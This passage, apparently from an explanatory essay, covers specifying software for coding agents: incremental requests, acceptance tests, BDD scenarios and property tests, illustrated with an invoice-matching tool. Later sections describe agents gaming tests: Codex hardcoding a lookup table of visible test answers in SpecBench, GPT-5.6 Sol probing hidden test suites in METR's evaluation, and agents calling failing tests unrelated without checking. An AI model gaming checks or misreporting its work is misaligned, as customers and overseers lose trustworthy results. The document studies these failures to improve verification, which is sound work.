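Extra tokens probably don't explain all of the improvement from progressive requests. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 19.7 percentage points while using 24% more tokens, whereas GPT-6 Astra gained half as much while using more than five times as many. But being sent back to the program may help an agent even if it then uses few tokens, and the agent with complete requirements was never sent back.

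Complete requirements also took the fewest tokens per working program, at 17.0 million including failed runs, compared with 23.4 million for progressive requests and 27.8 million for failure reports. A firm that can recognise a failed run could discard it and try again, though no model completed 20 of the 61 tasks this way.

The researchers fixed every requirement and the order of the requests before the agents started. Later requests only add to earlier ones, so the simulated user never changes a requirement. The progressive user behaves like a customer who has already written a complete specification and hands it over in portions. The result supports building in small steps, but not leaving the requirements open.

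No one in the experiment discovers a requirement. The researchers judged that 85 of the 147 groups of later requirements depended on information that the agent couldn't have had earlier. The complete specification includes these too, so it represents a customer who knew everything at the start. A real customer's first specification would leave some of them out, and an agent can't be expected to supply them. Requirements of this kind were already working before the user asked for them in only one of 956 checks. For 16 other groups, the earlier requests gave enough information to build the feature safely in advance, and agents had done so in a quarter of the checks.

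The simulated user is also more attentive than real customers, who have less time and miss more. Hidden checks find the faults, and a language model describes them in ordinary words. Even without failure reports, the user checks whether the next feature already works and asks only for what is missing. The agents never saw the checks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) instead shows agents some of the tests and measures specification gaming by the gap between results on visible and held-out tests.

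The gain from failure reports includes a good deal of chance. In 119 cases, a model failed a task with progressive requests alone but completed it when the user could also report failures. In 57 of those cases, the user sent no failure report, so the agent did better the second time by chance, not by repairing a reported failure. Chance also moved 28 tasks from success to failure. The average gain of 12.4 points accounts for changes in both directions.

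### What happens after someone reports a fault

The argument that rework takes little effort depends on the agent fully repairing any fault that someone reports. FeatureLoop recorded 733 stages at which an agent's first response failed and the user then described what was wrong. In 113 of them (15.4%), the agent got everything requested so far working within two reports. Of these recoveries, 95 came after the first report and 18 after the second.

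This figure somewhat understates how well the agents fixed reported faults. Each report describes at most two faults, but a stage counts as repaired only when everything requested so far works, so an agent could fix both reported faults and the stage could still count as a failure. The researchers also tracked individual requirements and found that agents repaired 20% of the failed ones, though the user had not necessarily mentioned each of them. They don't report how often an agent fixed the fault the user had described, which would be the most useful number.

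One unrepaired fault can also count as several failed stages. In a task on the chat program NextChat, Grok 4.6 repaired the first stage after a report, then introduced an error while revising the second. The error remained through the next four stages as the agent kept adding features, and only one of the six requirements worked at the end. The TypeScript tasks, including this one, account for 354 of the 733 failed stages. Agents recovered 4% of those, compared with 26% of the failed stages on all other tasks. Of the 363 complete runs in which the user had to report a fault, 27.5% ended in success.

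Agents were much better at adding features than at repairing them. When a request depended on new information, agents implemented it at the first attempt 77.3% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because agents only repair work they have already got wrong. This may also be why GPT-6 Astra recovered only 7 of its 58 failed stages despite having the highest final success rate. It had probably avoided many of the easier mistakes that weaker models made and then corrected.

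Later changes also broke some working features. Of the requirements that had passed and that the researchers rechecked at a later stage, 11.4% failed at some point. GPT-6 Astra had no failures among its 57 requirements, while Grok 4.6 had 13 among its 46.

The researchers found that in 75.3% of the 263 runs that failed despite the reports, the agent had never checked the program as the user would use it, or had tested a substitute. One agent tested an internal routine, which passed, while the live program kept using the old code. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) gives a more favourable account, in which software agents overlook their own mistakes but recover because their environment supplies rich feedback. Both accounts can be right, because a crash produces an error message that the agent can read, while booking a payment to the wrong invoice produces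 no such message.

On the nine FeatureLoop tasks that no model completed, about a third of the failures arose because different parts of the program treated the same data inconsistently. The invoice tool also needs this consistency, since its matching rule, ledger and reminder letters must all treat the same invoices as paid by a given transfer.

The premise that a reported fault leads to a complete repair is therefore false, at least for current agents on programs like these, although a customer who reports faults does end up with working software more often. The earlier model of asking now or fixing later assumed that £6 of agent work always repairs a noticed fault. But the agent may sometimes fail, leaving the firm to pay a developer £600. In that case, even with a 99% chance of noticing a wrong guess, deferring the question is cheaper than asking it for £100 only if the agent completes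 at least about 65% of the repairs. Agents may well manage that on a tool this small, but they fell far short of it in FeatureLoop.

### The same requirements by different routes

FeatureLoop's requirements only accumulate, whereas real customers also withdraw and replace them. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether such changes confuse an agent even when it has not yet written any code for the earlier requirements. Each of its five tasks had several sets of messages that ended in the same requirements. One set stated the requirements once, another repeated them, and a third spread them over several messages. In the remaining sets, the customer replaced an earlier rule or cancelled a temporary one. The agent read all the messages before it started coding on a fresh copy of the program.

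One task concerned a program that looks up stored passwords and keys. The program must report an error if a required one is missing, but may return a default value if an optional one is missing. In one set of messages, the customer asked for the old behaviour and then replaced that request with these two rules, but one agent that read the set built the old behaviour anyway.

On average, though, how the requirements were delivered made little difference. Agents succeeded 78.8% of the time when the requirements came in one direct statement and 78.7% of the time across the other four sets. When the customer had replaced or cancelled a rule, success was slightly above 80%. But results varied within individual cases. Of 100 cases in which an agent had succeeded with the direct statement and had a valid result for every other set, 35 included at least one failure on the other sets.

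Wu and colleagues conclude that the way requirements arrive can change which attempts succeed. The 35 failures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because an agent writes a different program each time it receives the same request, and each case gave it four more chances to fail. An agent that failed 10% of the time at random would fail at least one of four attempts in 34% of cases. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the randomness, but they don't report how often an agent that had succeeded with the direct statement failed when it received the same statement again. The failures also don't look like confusion about what the customer had changed, since repeating the requirements unchanged led to 19 failures and replacing a rule led to only 8.

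In *SpecPath*, spreading the requirements over several messages, with no coding in between, gave 77.7% success, which is no better than stating them directly. If this holds beyond the five tasks tested, progressive requests helped in FeatureLoop because the agents built in stages and returned to their work, not because they read the requirements in smaller pieces.

The earlier paper *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) suggested that conversation itself was the problem. The experiment split complete instructions for short tasks, such as school arithmetic problems, across several messages. The first message asked the general question, and each later one added a single fact or condition. Models did worse with the split instructions than with the complete ones. But they were answering short questions in a simulated chat, so the experiment is a poor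 guide to today's agents, which can run a program and see what happens.

SLUMP, a 2026 benchmark by Yan, Chen and Zhang, studies how coding agents lose faithfulness to a specification that emerges during the work. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), which examines how code degrades over repeated changes, cites SLUMP. Wu and colleagues point out that the code in such benchmarks often changes along with the conversation. A failure may therefore come from misreading the messages or from building on code that no longer fits.

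The Upwork jobs described earlier seem to contradict FeatureLoop, because success on those jobs fell sharply when agents alternated between asking questions and coding. Old code that has to be undone might explain the difference. An agent that starts coding before it has asked about combined transfers has to assume an answer, and the customer's actual answer may make part of the code wrong. FeatureLoop's requests mostly extend a program that already does what the user has asked for so far. If this explanation is right, the order of the requests matters a good deal, and the customer should raise early anything that would force the agent to undo its work.

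### An agent that writes the specification first

In *SpecFirst*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a different division of the work. Their agents had to rebuild 200 existing command-line programs from the documentation and a copy that they could run but not read. Ordinarily, one agent experiments with the program and writes the new version in the same session. SpecFirst splits these tasks between two agents. The first tries unusual inputs, provokes errors and combines options, and records its findings in a specification under six headings. The second builds from that specification and can still check against the original program.

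The separate specification helped all four models the researchers tried. GPT-5.5's average share of passed tests rose from 59.0% to 65.1%, and the share of programs that passed at least 90% of their tests tripled, from 5.5% to 16.5%. GPT-5.4 mini had the smallest gain, from 39.1% to 41.8%.

While rebuilding a program called gomplate, an agent working alone listed all the program's groups of functions near the start. It never mentioned six of those groups again and left them out of the finished program, which then failed 126 tests. A written specification containing the list would have given the building agent a reminder that didn't depend on its memory of a long session.

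Chen and colleagues argue that more computing effort alone would not have helped the agents without a specification, because they all stopped voluntarily, typically after using 2% to 18% of their permitted steps. This shows that the step limit didn't hold them back, but they might still have done better if somebody had told them to look again. The same doubt applies to FeatureLoop's agents with complete requirements. In both experiments, the less successful arrangement had one agent do everything in a single session and decide when it had finished.

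The agents in SpecFirst could also settle any question about behaviour by running the original program, which always gave the right answer. A customer with a new idea has no such program to provide. The results support collecting facts and writing them down before coding, but they don't show that an agent could get an equally good specification from the bookkeeper.

### Restarting from a consolidated specification

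A customer can use early versions to discover what they want, then write a complete specification and start again from it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, calls such fresh starts "consolidated-spec restarts".

Suppose the bookkeeper has tried the invoice tool for two weeks and asked for a dozen changes. The owner has the agent gather everything that still applies into one document, and the bookkeeper reads and corrects it. A new session then starts with the document but without the old conversation.

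The document has to be complete. While preparing their messages, Wu and colleagues had to rewrite four because a customer who restated only some of the rules seemed to be dropping the rest. They suggest, but haven't tested, a ledger in which each requirement has a name and a status, such as active, replaced or cancelled, and the agent plans its work from the active ones. Their results suggest that consolidation alone may not help much, since agents did about as well from messages containing replaced or cancelled rules as from a direct statement. However, those exchanges were much shorter than two weeks of requests.

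The owner also has to decide whether to keep the code. If a new session starts from the old program, any assumptions still hidden in it will remain. Rebuilding from scratch removes them, and with an agent it may take little effort. But an agent that builds everything from the whole document in one session is in much the same position as FeatureLoop's agents with complete requirements, which had the lowest success rate of the three arrangements. It is probably better to write the complete document and then have the agent build from it one part at a time, with the bookkeeper trying each part. None of these experiments tested that combination with a real customer.

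A rebuild can also lose features that nobody wrote down. The first version may have listed the largest debts at the top, and the bookkeeper may rely on that order without having asked for it. Before discarding the old tool, the firm can run both versions on the same month of payments and have the bookkeeper check every difference.

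## Acceptance tests and behaviour scenarios as specifications

Even when an agent builds one part at a time, somebody has to decide how much of each part to specify first. In acceptance-test-driven development, the customer and the developers agree on all the requirements for the next increment just before they build it, and leave later increments open. They write these requirements as examples that a computer can run against the program. This is a middle position in the old dispute over up-front specification, because it combines precise specification with small steps.

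### From a conversation to a permanent check

Suppose the next part of the invoice tool to be built is its matching rule. The owner and the bookkeeper start by talking through real payments. When the owner asks whether clients ever pay two bills at once, the bookkeeper remembers last year's transfer of £1,050. They write the case down as an example, with a starting situation, an event and the result they expect.

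A programmer or an agent then turns the example into a test, a short piece of code that creates the two invoices, feeds in the transfer and compares the program's result with the expected one. They run the test before anyone writes the matching rule, and the test should fail. If it passes, either the program already handles the case or the test doesn't check anything. The agent then writes code until the test passes, and the bookkeeper tries the increment.

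The test stays in the project and runs again whenever the program changes. If the firm keeps a test that checks whether the largest debt is at the top of the list, a rebuilt tool that puts a smaller debt there will fail that test.

In Extreme Programming, customers were supposed to specify the acceptance tests, which is hard for people who don't program. According to the blog post *FIT for testing* (2002), Ward Cunningham designed a tool called Fit to address this problem. The customer fills in a table in which each row is one example, with columns for the inputs and the expected result. Programmers connect the table to the software, and Fit colours a result green if the program produces it and red if it doesn't.

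Behaviour-driven development (BDD) uses sentences instead of tables. In their usual form, "given" introduces the situation, "when" the event and "then" the result. Tools such as Cucumber run these sentences as tests. Dan North published the form in 2006, and *Given When Then* (2013) credits it to him and Chris Matts.

In *Specification by Example*, Adzic (2011) collected practices of this kind from teams he had interviewed. According to his chapter *Living documentation*, people who talk about acceptance-test-driven development mostly value the automated tests, which give developers a clear target and reveal when a change breaks an old feature. People who talk about BDD care more about the shared understanding they gain from working out the scenarios. Adzic drew his patterns from the most successful of those teams (*Key process patterns*), so they don't show how often other teams tried the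 same practices and gave up.

Test-driven development at the unit level also starts with a failing test, but a programmer writes it for one small piece of code. For the invoice tool, a unit test might check that a function removes spaces from a payment reference, and the bookkeeper can't judge whether that is right. *The Truth about BDD* (Uncle Bob, 2008) describes BDD as a variation on test-driven development in which developers state requirements as requirements instead of as unit tests. Both kinds of test are useful, because a program can pass every unit test even if its pieces don't work together.

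### Three scenarios and a wrong program

"Match bank payments to open invoices" leaves several things unclear. One is whether a single transfer can pay more than one invoice, which a scenario can settle:

> Given a client has open invoices for £400 and £650, when the client sends one transfer of £1,050, then the tool marks both invoices as paid.

The request also doesn't explain whether money goes to the oldest debt or to the invoice with the same amount:

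> Given a client has open invoices for £400 from March and £650 from April, when the client sends £650, then the tool marks the April invoice as paid and leaves the March invoice open.

And "match" might or might not include amounts that are nearly right:

> Given a client has one open invoice for £400, when the client sends £380, then the tool leaves the invoice open and puts the transfer on a list for the bookkeeper.

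Suppose the agent finds that the bank abbreviates clients' names, so comparing names rejects many correct matches, and it drops the comparison. The finished program matches each transfer to any open invoices that add up to the same amount, whoever owes them. It passes all three scenarios because each has only one client. In the firm's real ledger, though, it can match one client's £380 transfer to another client's £380 invoice. The firm then sends a reminder to the client who paid and stops asking the other for money.

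The owner can exclude this program by adding a second client to a scenario, but other wrong programs will still pass. Sion and April (2026) state in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that, in general, far more programs pass a finite set of tests than satisfy the specification, because the tests sample only a small part of the possible inputs.

A person reading the three scenarios probably won't notice the gap, because people take it for granted that clients pay their own bills. An agent also has to infer a rule from the examples. The consultancy Thoughtworks compares BDD examples to few-shot prompting, in which people show a model a few examples of what they want. This works only if the model generalises from the examples as the customer intended.

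### Rules, absences and combinations

Some requirements apply to every case, such as the rule that a transfer pays only the sender's invoices. Examples can illustrate this rule but can't state it. The same is true of rules about what must never happen. A scenario can check that one client gets no reminder on one occasion, but not that the tool never sends a reminder for a paid invoice.

Examples also tend to miss combinations, because people usually write scenarios for one feature at a time. Suppose all the matching and reminder scenarios pass. The bookkeeper then undoes a wrong match, which reopens an invoice that was due six weeks ago, and the tool sends a reminder before the bookkeeper has booked the right payment. No scenario included both a correction and a reminder. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, and nobody will write a scenario for each. Thoughtworks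 advises covering the critical path without listing every case. That keeps a specification readable, but the agent has to work out the remaining cases.

A property, or invariant, is a rule that must hold whatever the input. The firm could write two:

- Every invoice that a transfer pays belongs to the client who sent the transfer.
- The invoices that a transfer pays never add up to more than the transfer.

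A property-based testing tool generates many random ledgers and bank files, runs the program on each, and reports any result that breaks a rule. It would expose the wrong program once it generated a transfer from one client that matched another client's invoice. Piskala recommends property-based tests for agents because the rule applies to every program a model might write from the same specification.

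The firm still needs the examples, because a program that never matches anything satisfies both rules. The random data must also be varied enough, since a generator that creates one client at a time will never reveal a violation of the first rule. A universal rule is easier to get wrong than an example. If a parent company pays its subsidiary's invoices, the first rule is false, and the bookkeeper may not remember this until the tool rejects a good payment.

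### When customers were supposed to write the tests

James Shore once coordinated the Fit project and introduced the tool to his consulting clients. In *The Problems With Acceptance Testing* (2010), he explains why he no longer recommends it. Customers weren't interested in writing examples, and they often couldn't understand or didn't trust tests that other people had written. Testers usually ended up writing the examples instead, which he thought defeated the purpose. Teams also tended to write tests that ran the whole system from end to end. These were slow and broke easily, and a large collection of them became a burden to maintain.

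*The Art of Agile Development* (Shore and Warden, 2008) included a section on automating customers' examples, but Shore later gave up the automation and added a note telling readers to ignore the section. He still asks customers for concrete examples when a topic is complicated, and has them look at new features with a programmer, who makes changes on the spot.

This is one consultant's experience, but he had good reason to want Fit to succeed. *Behaviour Driven Development Scenario Generation with Large Language Models* (Rathnayake, Shahin and Abaei, 2026) summarises earlier research that found similar problems with BDD: scenarios were often too imprecise to turn into tests, took a long time to write, mostly covered cases where everything goes right, and needed considerable effort to keep up to date.

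Duplicate scenarios make the upkeep worse. If nine scenarios mention a three-day wait before reminders, somebody has to edit all nine when the firm changes the wait to five days. An industrial case study, *Streamlining Acceptance Test Generation for Mobile Applications Through Large Language Models* (2025), describes a system that generates every plausible scenario and then removes those that overlap in meaning.

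Agents can now do much of this editing, but an agent that edits a failing scenario may be changing a requirement without asking the customer. It is also unclear how much upkeep agent-written tests need in the long term. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) calls for studies of how often developers later rewrite, disable or remove them.

### Agents as authors of scenarios and tests

Rathnayake and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini write scenarios for 500 user stories from one software company. A user story is a short request, such as "As a content manager, I want to apply time-bound permissions to shared files". The models wrote poor scenarios from the stories alone and good ones from detailed descriptions of the requirements. Newer models would have the same difficulty, because a one-sentence story doesn't contain the rules the scenarios are supposed to illustrate.

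Models also tend to omit failure cases. *Epic-Organized vs. Requirement-Aligned Gherkin* (2026) cites this as a consistent weakness of GPT-type models, so its prompt required at least one failure or edge case for every feature.

When agents write tests, the order of work matters. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that five models had written for short Python tasks. Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as its faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when the model started afresh with only the task description. Both figures are low partly because the researchers deliberately kept faults that were hard to detect.

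When a model saw the task description as well as the code, its tests detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests it wrote from the code alone. The tests ran nearly the same share of the program's lines in either order, so the researchers suspect that the difference lies in the results the tests expected. Tests written after the model had summarised the code detected 15.5 points fewer faults than tests written from the description alone. This problem may also affect the mobile-app system above, which gives its model summaries of the existing code along with the acceptance criteria.

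Tests written before the code can still be wrong. *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes tests, then code, and can revise both after each run. Using GPT-5-mini, the agent wrote 455 functions for existing Python projects, and 78.2% of them passed the projects' own tests, which it never saw. Only 70.1% passed when it wasn't allowed to revise its tests, so being able to correct a bad test evidently helped. But most of the functions that failed the projects' tests had passed the agent's own, so the code and tests agreed with each other while both missed what the function should do.

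The same thing happens on larger jobs. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten coding agents 73 tasks that involved extending a feature in stages. The agents received written acceptance criteria for each stage, and hidden tests checked the result. Agents finished 73.8% of the stages with their own last test passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so an agent's own passing test was almost no evidence that the work was right.

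The agents usually hadn't ignored the criteria. Even when their checks addressed every criterion, the pass rate was only slightly better, at 54.9% of stages. A test can address the right criterion and still expect the wrong result. Wang and colleagues examined 239 stages that failed the hidden tests even though the agent had tested every criterion, its own tests had passed, and the preceding stage hadn't failed. Faulty logic or a misread specification accounted for 54.4% of these failures, and missed cases or incomplete work for 24.3%. In 34 of 60 sampled cases, the specification explicitly stated the first expectation that the program failed to meet.

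Failing tests didn't help much either. Agents finished 367 stages with a failing test, and in 321 of them they described the failure as unrelated or already there. They had first run the test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages, which would have shown whether the failure was already there.

### How separate the tests have to be

A second agent that checks the work may not catch a mistake that the code and the tests share. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models with the same blind spots will both miss a fault about as often as one model alone would. If each model misses 20% of faults, both will miss the same fault 4% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time when they miss the same faults.

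A flawed specification produces shared mistakes too. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote 48 versions of the same program. The versions failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their mistakes had been unrelated. The researchers repeatedly traced the faults to a few weak points in the specification. A customer could look for points where many versions go wrong, since the specification probably needs to explain those better.

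Sion and April tested two kinds of separation. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services from detailed specifications and write its own tests. They then checked how many of 46 planted faults various sets of tests would detect:

| Who wrote the tests | Faults detected |
| --- | --- |
| The agent that built the service | 85.1% |
| The same model in a new conversation | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 in a new conversation | 85.1% |

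Using a new conversation helped, but using a different company's model didn't. Only one pair of models was compared, so GPT-5.5 may just have been worse at the job. Extra effort may also explain some of the gain, because the separate testers saw altered programs that their first tests had missed and could add tests for them. On one of the three services, the builder's tests did as well as those the same model wrote in a new conversation.

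In Sion and April's experiment, testers that could read the code from the start detected slightly more faults than testers that saw only the specification. Konstantinou and colleagues found the opposite, probably because their code was faulty, while the builder in Sion and April's experiment wrote correct code every time. Since nobody knows in advance whether the code is right, it seems safest to work as the best-performing tester did, writing tests from the specification, keeping them unchanged, and adding more after reading the code.

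The builder never misread its specification, so the experiment measured only how many behaviours the builder left untested. It provides no figure for the more worrying case, in which the builder misunderstands the customer and writes tests that confirm the misunderstanding. The experiment does suggest that a separate reader can ask useful questions. One service's specification did not say whether an empty payment key (a code that prevents a repeated request from paying twice) was valid. Testers that started from the specification asked about this, but the builder never did.

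### When a person sets or approves the criteria

A separate tester still works from whatever somebody wrote down, including any mistakes. Tests can also contain mistakes of their own. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) reports two cases in which an agent rebuilding an application treated an error in the measurements behind its tests as a real requirement and reproduced it.

The bookkeeper can take twenty of last year's transfers and write down which invoices each one paid. Tests based on that list contain facts about the firm that agents can't supply and that don't depend on an agent's reading of the request. Approving tests that an agent has drafted takes less time but is a weaker check. The bookkeeper will probably notice a wrong result in a list of ten scenarios, but may not notice that the list has no combined transfer.

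Approval works better when the agent picks cases where two readings of the request give different results. Yu and colleagues describe an earlier system, TiCoder, in which a model proposes tests to clarify what the user wants. An agent could show the bookkeeper the March and April invoices and a payment of £650, and ask which invoice the payment settles. The bookkeeper can answer without reading any code or even a full scenario.

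Sion and April want a person to approve a "Verification Contract" before building starts. It lists what the finished software must guarantee and what evidence will count. In their example, the contract forbids any user from ever receiving another user's document, whether by direct request, search or export, and marks as undecided whether an administrator may read everything. Such a contract covers the universal rules that scenarios can't state. However, they haven't tried such contracts with real customers. Their testers worked directly from the specification, and none raised the question about the administrator.

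An agent also needs a way to dispute an approved test without changing it. In Sion and April's experiment, the builder could reject a reported failure and give its reasons. One builder correctly objected that the test functions were running without the inputs they needed. A fault in the researchers' testing program had caused this, and 282 tests had wrongly failed. Even with those tests repaired, the best tester would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs, mostly by requiring behaviour that the specification left open.

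Somebody then has to decide what is wrong. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark of tests that agents write from specifications, distinguishes mistakes in the test from misleading or missing parts of the specification. An agent can correct a mistake in its own test. If the specification doesn't cover a client who sends £380 for a £400 invoice, the bookkeeper has to decide how to handle it, and that decision becomes the next scenario.

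## Whether more iterations correct specification gaming

When the bookkeeper decides how to handle £380 sent for a £400 invoice, the agent learns something it couldn't have learned by rerunning its own tests. Most of an agent's iterations involve no such person. The agent changes the code, repeats the same check and keeps whatever scores better. The third premise of the cheap-rework argument is that the signal behind each iteration tracks what the customer wants, so the argument depends on these rounds also bringing the software closer to that.

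### A match rate that can't go any higher

Suppose the agent tries three matching rules on the same month of 200 transfers, with these invented results:

| Rule | Transfers matched | Matched correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same client and same amount | 176 (88%) | 175 |
| The same, plus transfers that pay several invoices | 186 (93%) | 185 |
| The client's oldest open invoice, whatever the amount | 200 (100%) | 150 |

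The owner's target is a 95% match rate, so an agent that goes by that rate keeps the oldest-invoice rule, which reaches 100%. Another round won't fix this, because better handling of combined transfers can't raise the rate further, and going back to the 93% rule would look like a loss. Iteration entrenches the gaming when every round selects by the same imperfect check.

Suppose the bookkeeper picks ten of the 200 transfers at random and works out by hand which invoices each one paid. The sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one transfer that the oldest-invoice rule matched wrongly. The check works because the agent didn't choose the rule to fit the bookkeeper's answers. Iteration corrects gaming when a round adds information independent of what the agent has been optimising.

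*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a step as a sign of overoptimisation if the score rises while independently judged quality falls. The move to the oldest-invoice rule fits this description because the match rate rises by seven points while 35 fewer transfers are matched correctly.

This can happen even if the agent never looks for a shortcut. Suppose each new version has a 2% chance of containing a blunder that pushes the match rate to 100%, and no sound version reaches 100%. If the agent writes 50 versions and keeps the one with the highest rate, it has a 64% chance of keeping one with a blunder. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) calls this the "overfitting tax". The more candidates a search ranks by an imperfect score, the more likely the score is to overrate the winner.

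### Thirty programs with two sets of tests

Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench to measure how far visible test results overstate the quality of a program. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel, at about 110,000 lines. The agent receives a specification, some skeleton code and visible tests that each cover one feature. The held-out tests combine those features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The specification already requires the features to work together, so the held-out tests add no new requirements. SpecBench measures the overstatement as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

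Each coding agent worked inside a search program that repeatedly sent it back to the code and selected which version to continue from. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but did much worse on the held-out tests. Claude Code's average gap between the two was 43 to 48 points under all three search methods.

Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The invoice tool would be smaller than most of these programs, which suggests a modest gap.

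The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and it increased in the later steps for Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and Claude Code. The worst gaps often increased too.

In one run, Codex had to write a C compiler. It produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the run, it put the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The new program recognised each visible test and looked up the answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search method, AIDE, builds on the version with the best visible score, so it kept the table and dropped the real compiler.

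But choosing versions by their visible score can't be the only cause of the growing gaps. Linear, a simpler search method, always continues from the latest version whatever its score, and its gaps also grew, probably because the agent still aimed each change at the visible tests. Autoresearch, another method, keeps the best-scoring version so far, yet its typical gap stayed fairly flat. Selecting by an imperfect check is risky, but these results don't show that it always widens the gap.

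Zhao and colleagues also tried adding visible tests that combine features. On the database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler task the gap rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. The researchers think richer tests help an agent that is capable of the work but hasn't had the right feedback, and can widen the gap when the combinations are too hard for it.

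### A compiler tested only on valid programs

Zhao and colleagues also tested a much larger C compiler, which they say Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. The project used the GCC torture suite, a collection of over 900 compiler tests, and the finished compiler passes them all. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. This gap of 14.5 points is smaller than the median of 55 for agents that worked alone on the same task.

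Almost all the compiler's failures came from 61 tests containing invalid programs, which it should have rejected. For example, it accepted a program that passed three values to a function that takes two. Zhao and colleagues report that the torture suite checks only valid programs. Testing a single invalid program could have revealed the fault, while another hundred rounds against the suite would not have. The invoice tool's tests would have a similar gap if they included only payments from clients who owe money.

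The 14.5 points probably understate the problem. Of the 299 held-out tests, 150 came from the torture suite, which the compiler had already passed. If it passed all of those again, it passed only about two-thirds of the other 149.

### Gaming or unfinished work

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which goes too far. Nothing suggests that Claude's compiler gamed its tests, since the tests left out part of the language. The researchers inspected programs from the main experiment and found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. Far more often, the agent had built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. The researchers write that this wasn't deliberate. The program can answer simple queries,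 so it has some use beyond passing the tests.

This kind of unfinished work widens the gap just as gaming does, so the gap can't be used to tell them apart. When an agent passes nearly every visible test, the gap is roughly the share of held-out tests it fails, for whatever reason. Large programs are harder to get right, so the gap would probably grow with size even if no agent took a shortcut. Stronger models passed about as many visible tests as weaker models but more of the held-out ones, so their gaps were smaller, as one would expect if much of the gap came from difficulty.

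Whether the result was gamed or just unfinished matters less for the third premise, because a perfect visible score misleads the customer either way. It matters more for the remedy, because an accurate description of the failing query may be enough to get unfinished work completed, while a gamed result needs a different check.

### Self-criticism, tests and hidden scores

*MineValiCoder* (2026) describes an older experiment, Self-Refine, in which a model criticises its own code in words and then revises it. Because the model receives no outside information, it may "correct" code that was right. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) examined models that keep searching a program for bugs until they find none. They sometimes damaged correct code by fixing bugs that didn't exist, and some kept cycling through such fixes.

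Using another model as the judge doesn't necessarily solve this. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who adjusted a judge's instructions until it agreed with people 80% of the time on 15 examples. On the full set of 54, it agreed 51.9% of the time. The developers had overfitted the judge to the 15 examples, in much the same way as an agent overfits code to visible tests.

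Loops that run tests have a better record, at least for a few rounds. *SAFEdit* (2026) summarises earlier research in which test feedback helped models repair programs over several rounds, after which the gains shrank and overfitting sometimes made the results worse. Yu and colleagues' test-writing agent improved quickly at first and levelled off after six or seven rounds. In a preliminary experiment in *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), Claude Code translated ten existing programs, then returned to each translation in fresh sessions, for five attempts in total. Success on hidden tests rose by an average of 11 points. However, like the agents that ported Bun, these agents could consult the original program as well as their own tests.

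In an earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, the gap between the visible score and the real goal grew with more iterations. Models spent 100 steps speeding up small routines for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the routine by itself, and the real goal was to speed up the training of a whole AI model that used it. The share of tasks that improved on the visible score exceeded the share that improved on the real goal by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100. This gap also grows when the visible score improves and the real result stays the same, so it doesn't show that the routines got worse.

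The researchers then had the models review their own history for signs of gaming. Reviewing after every improvement in the visible score reduced the rate of gaming from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics routines but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a second set of problems. Reviewing after a random 15% of steps helped with the graphics routines, but reviewing after 10% or 20% didn't. Chance seems the most likely explanation for that pattern.

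Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, changed how the loop selects rewrites. One agent repeatedly rewrote the program that controls a second agent. The second agent saw one set of scores while it worked, but the loop kept a rewrite only if it improved a different, hidden set. Over eight days, it kept seven of 99 rewrites. On tasks not used for selection, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for an agent that people had developed over two years.

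The result is good evidence that repeated selection can reduce gaming if it uses information the working agent can't see, but the researchers didn't repeat the process with visible scores, so general improvements to the agent may account for part of the drop. The final rate was still about a third.

### Shortcuts by recent models

SpecBench might suggest that gaming will fade as models improve. In June 2026, however, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

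| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Counted as failure, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. One method it saw was for the model to make intermediate submissions containing code that revealed information about the hidden test suite. Each extra submission gave the model another chance to learn about a check that was supposed to be independent, which is a risk for anyone who relies on hidden tests.

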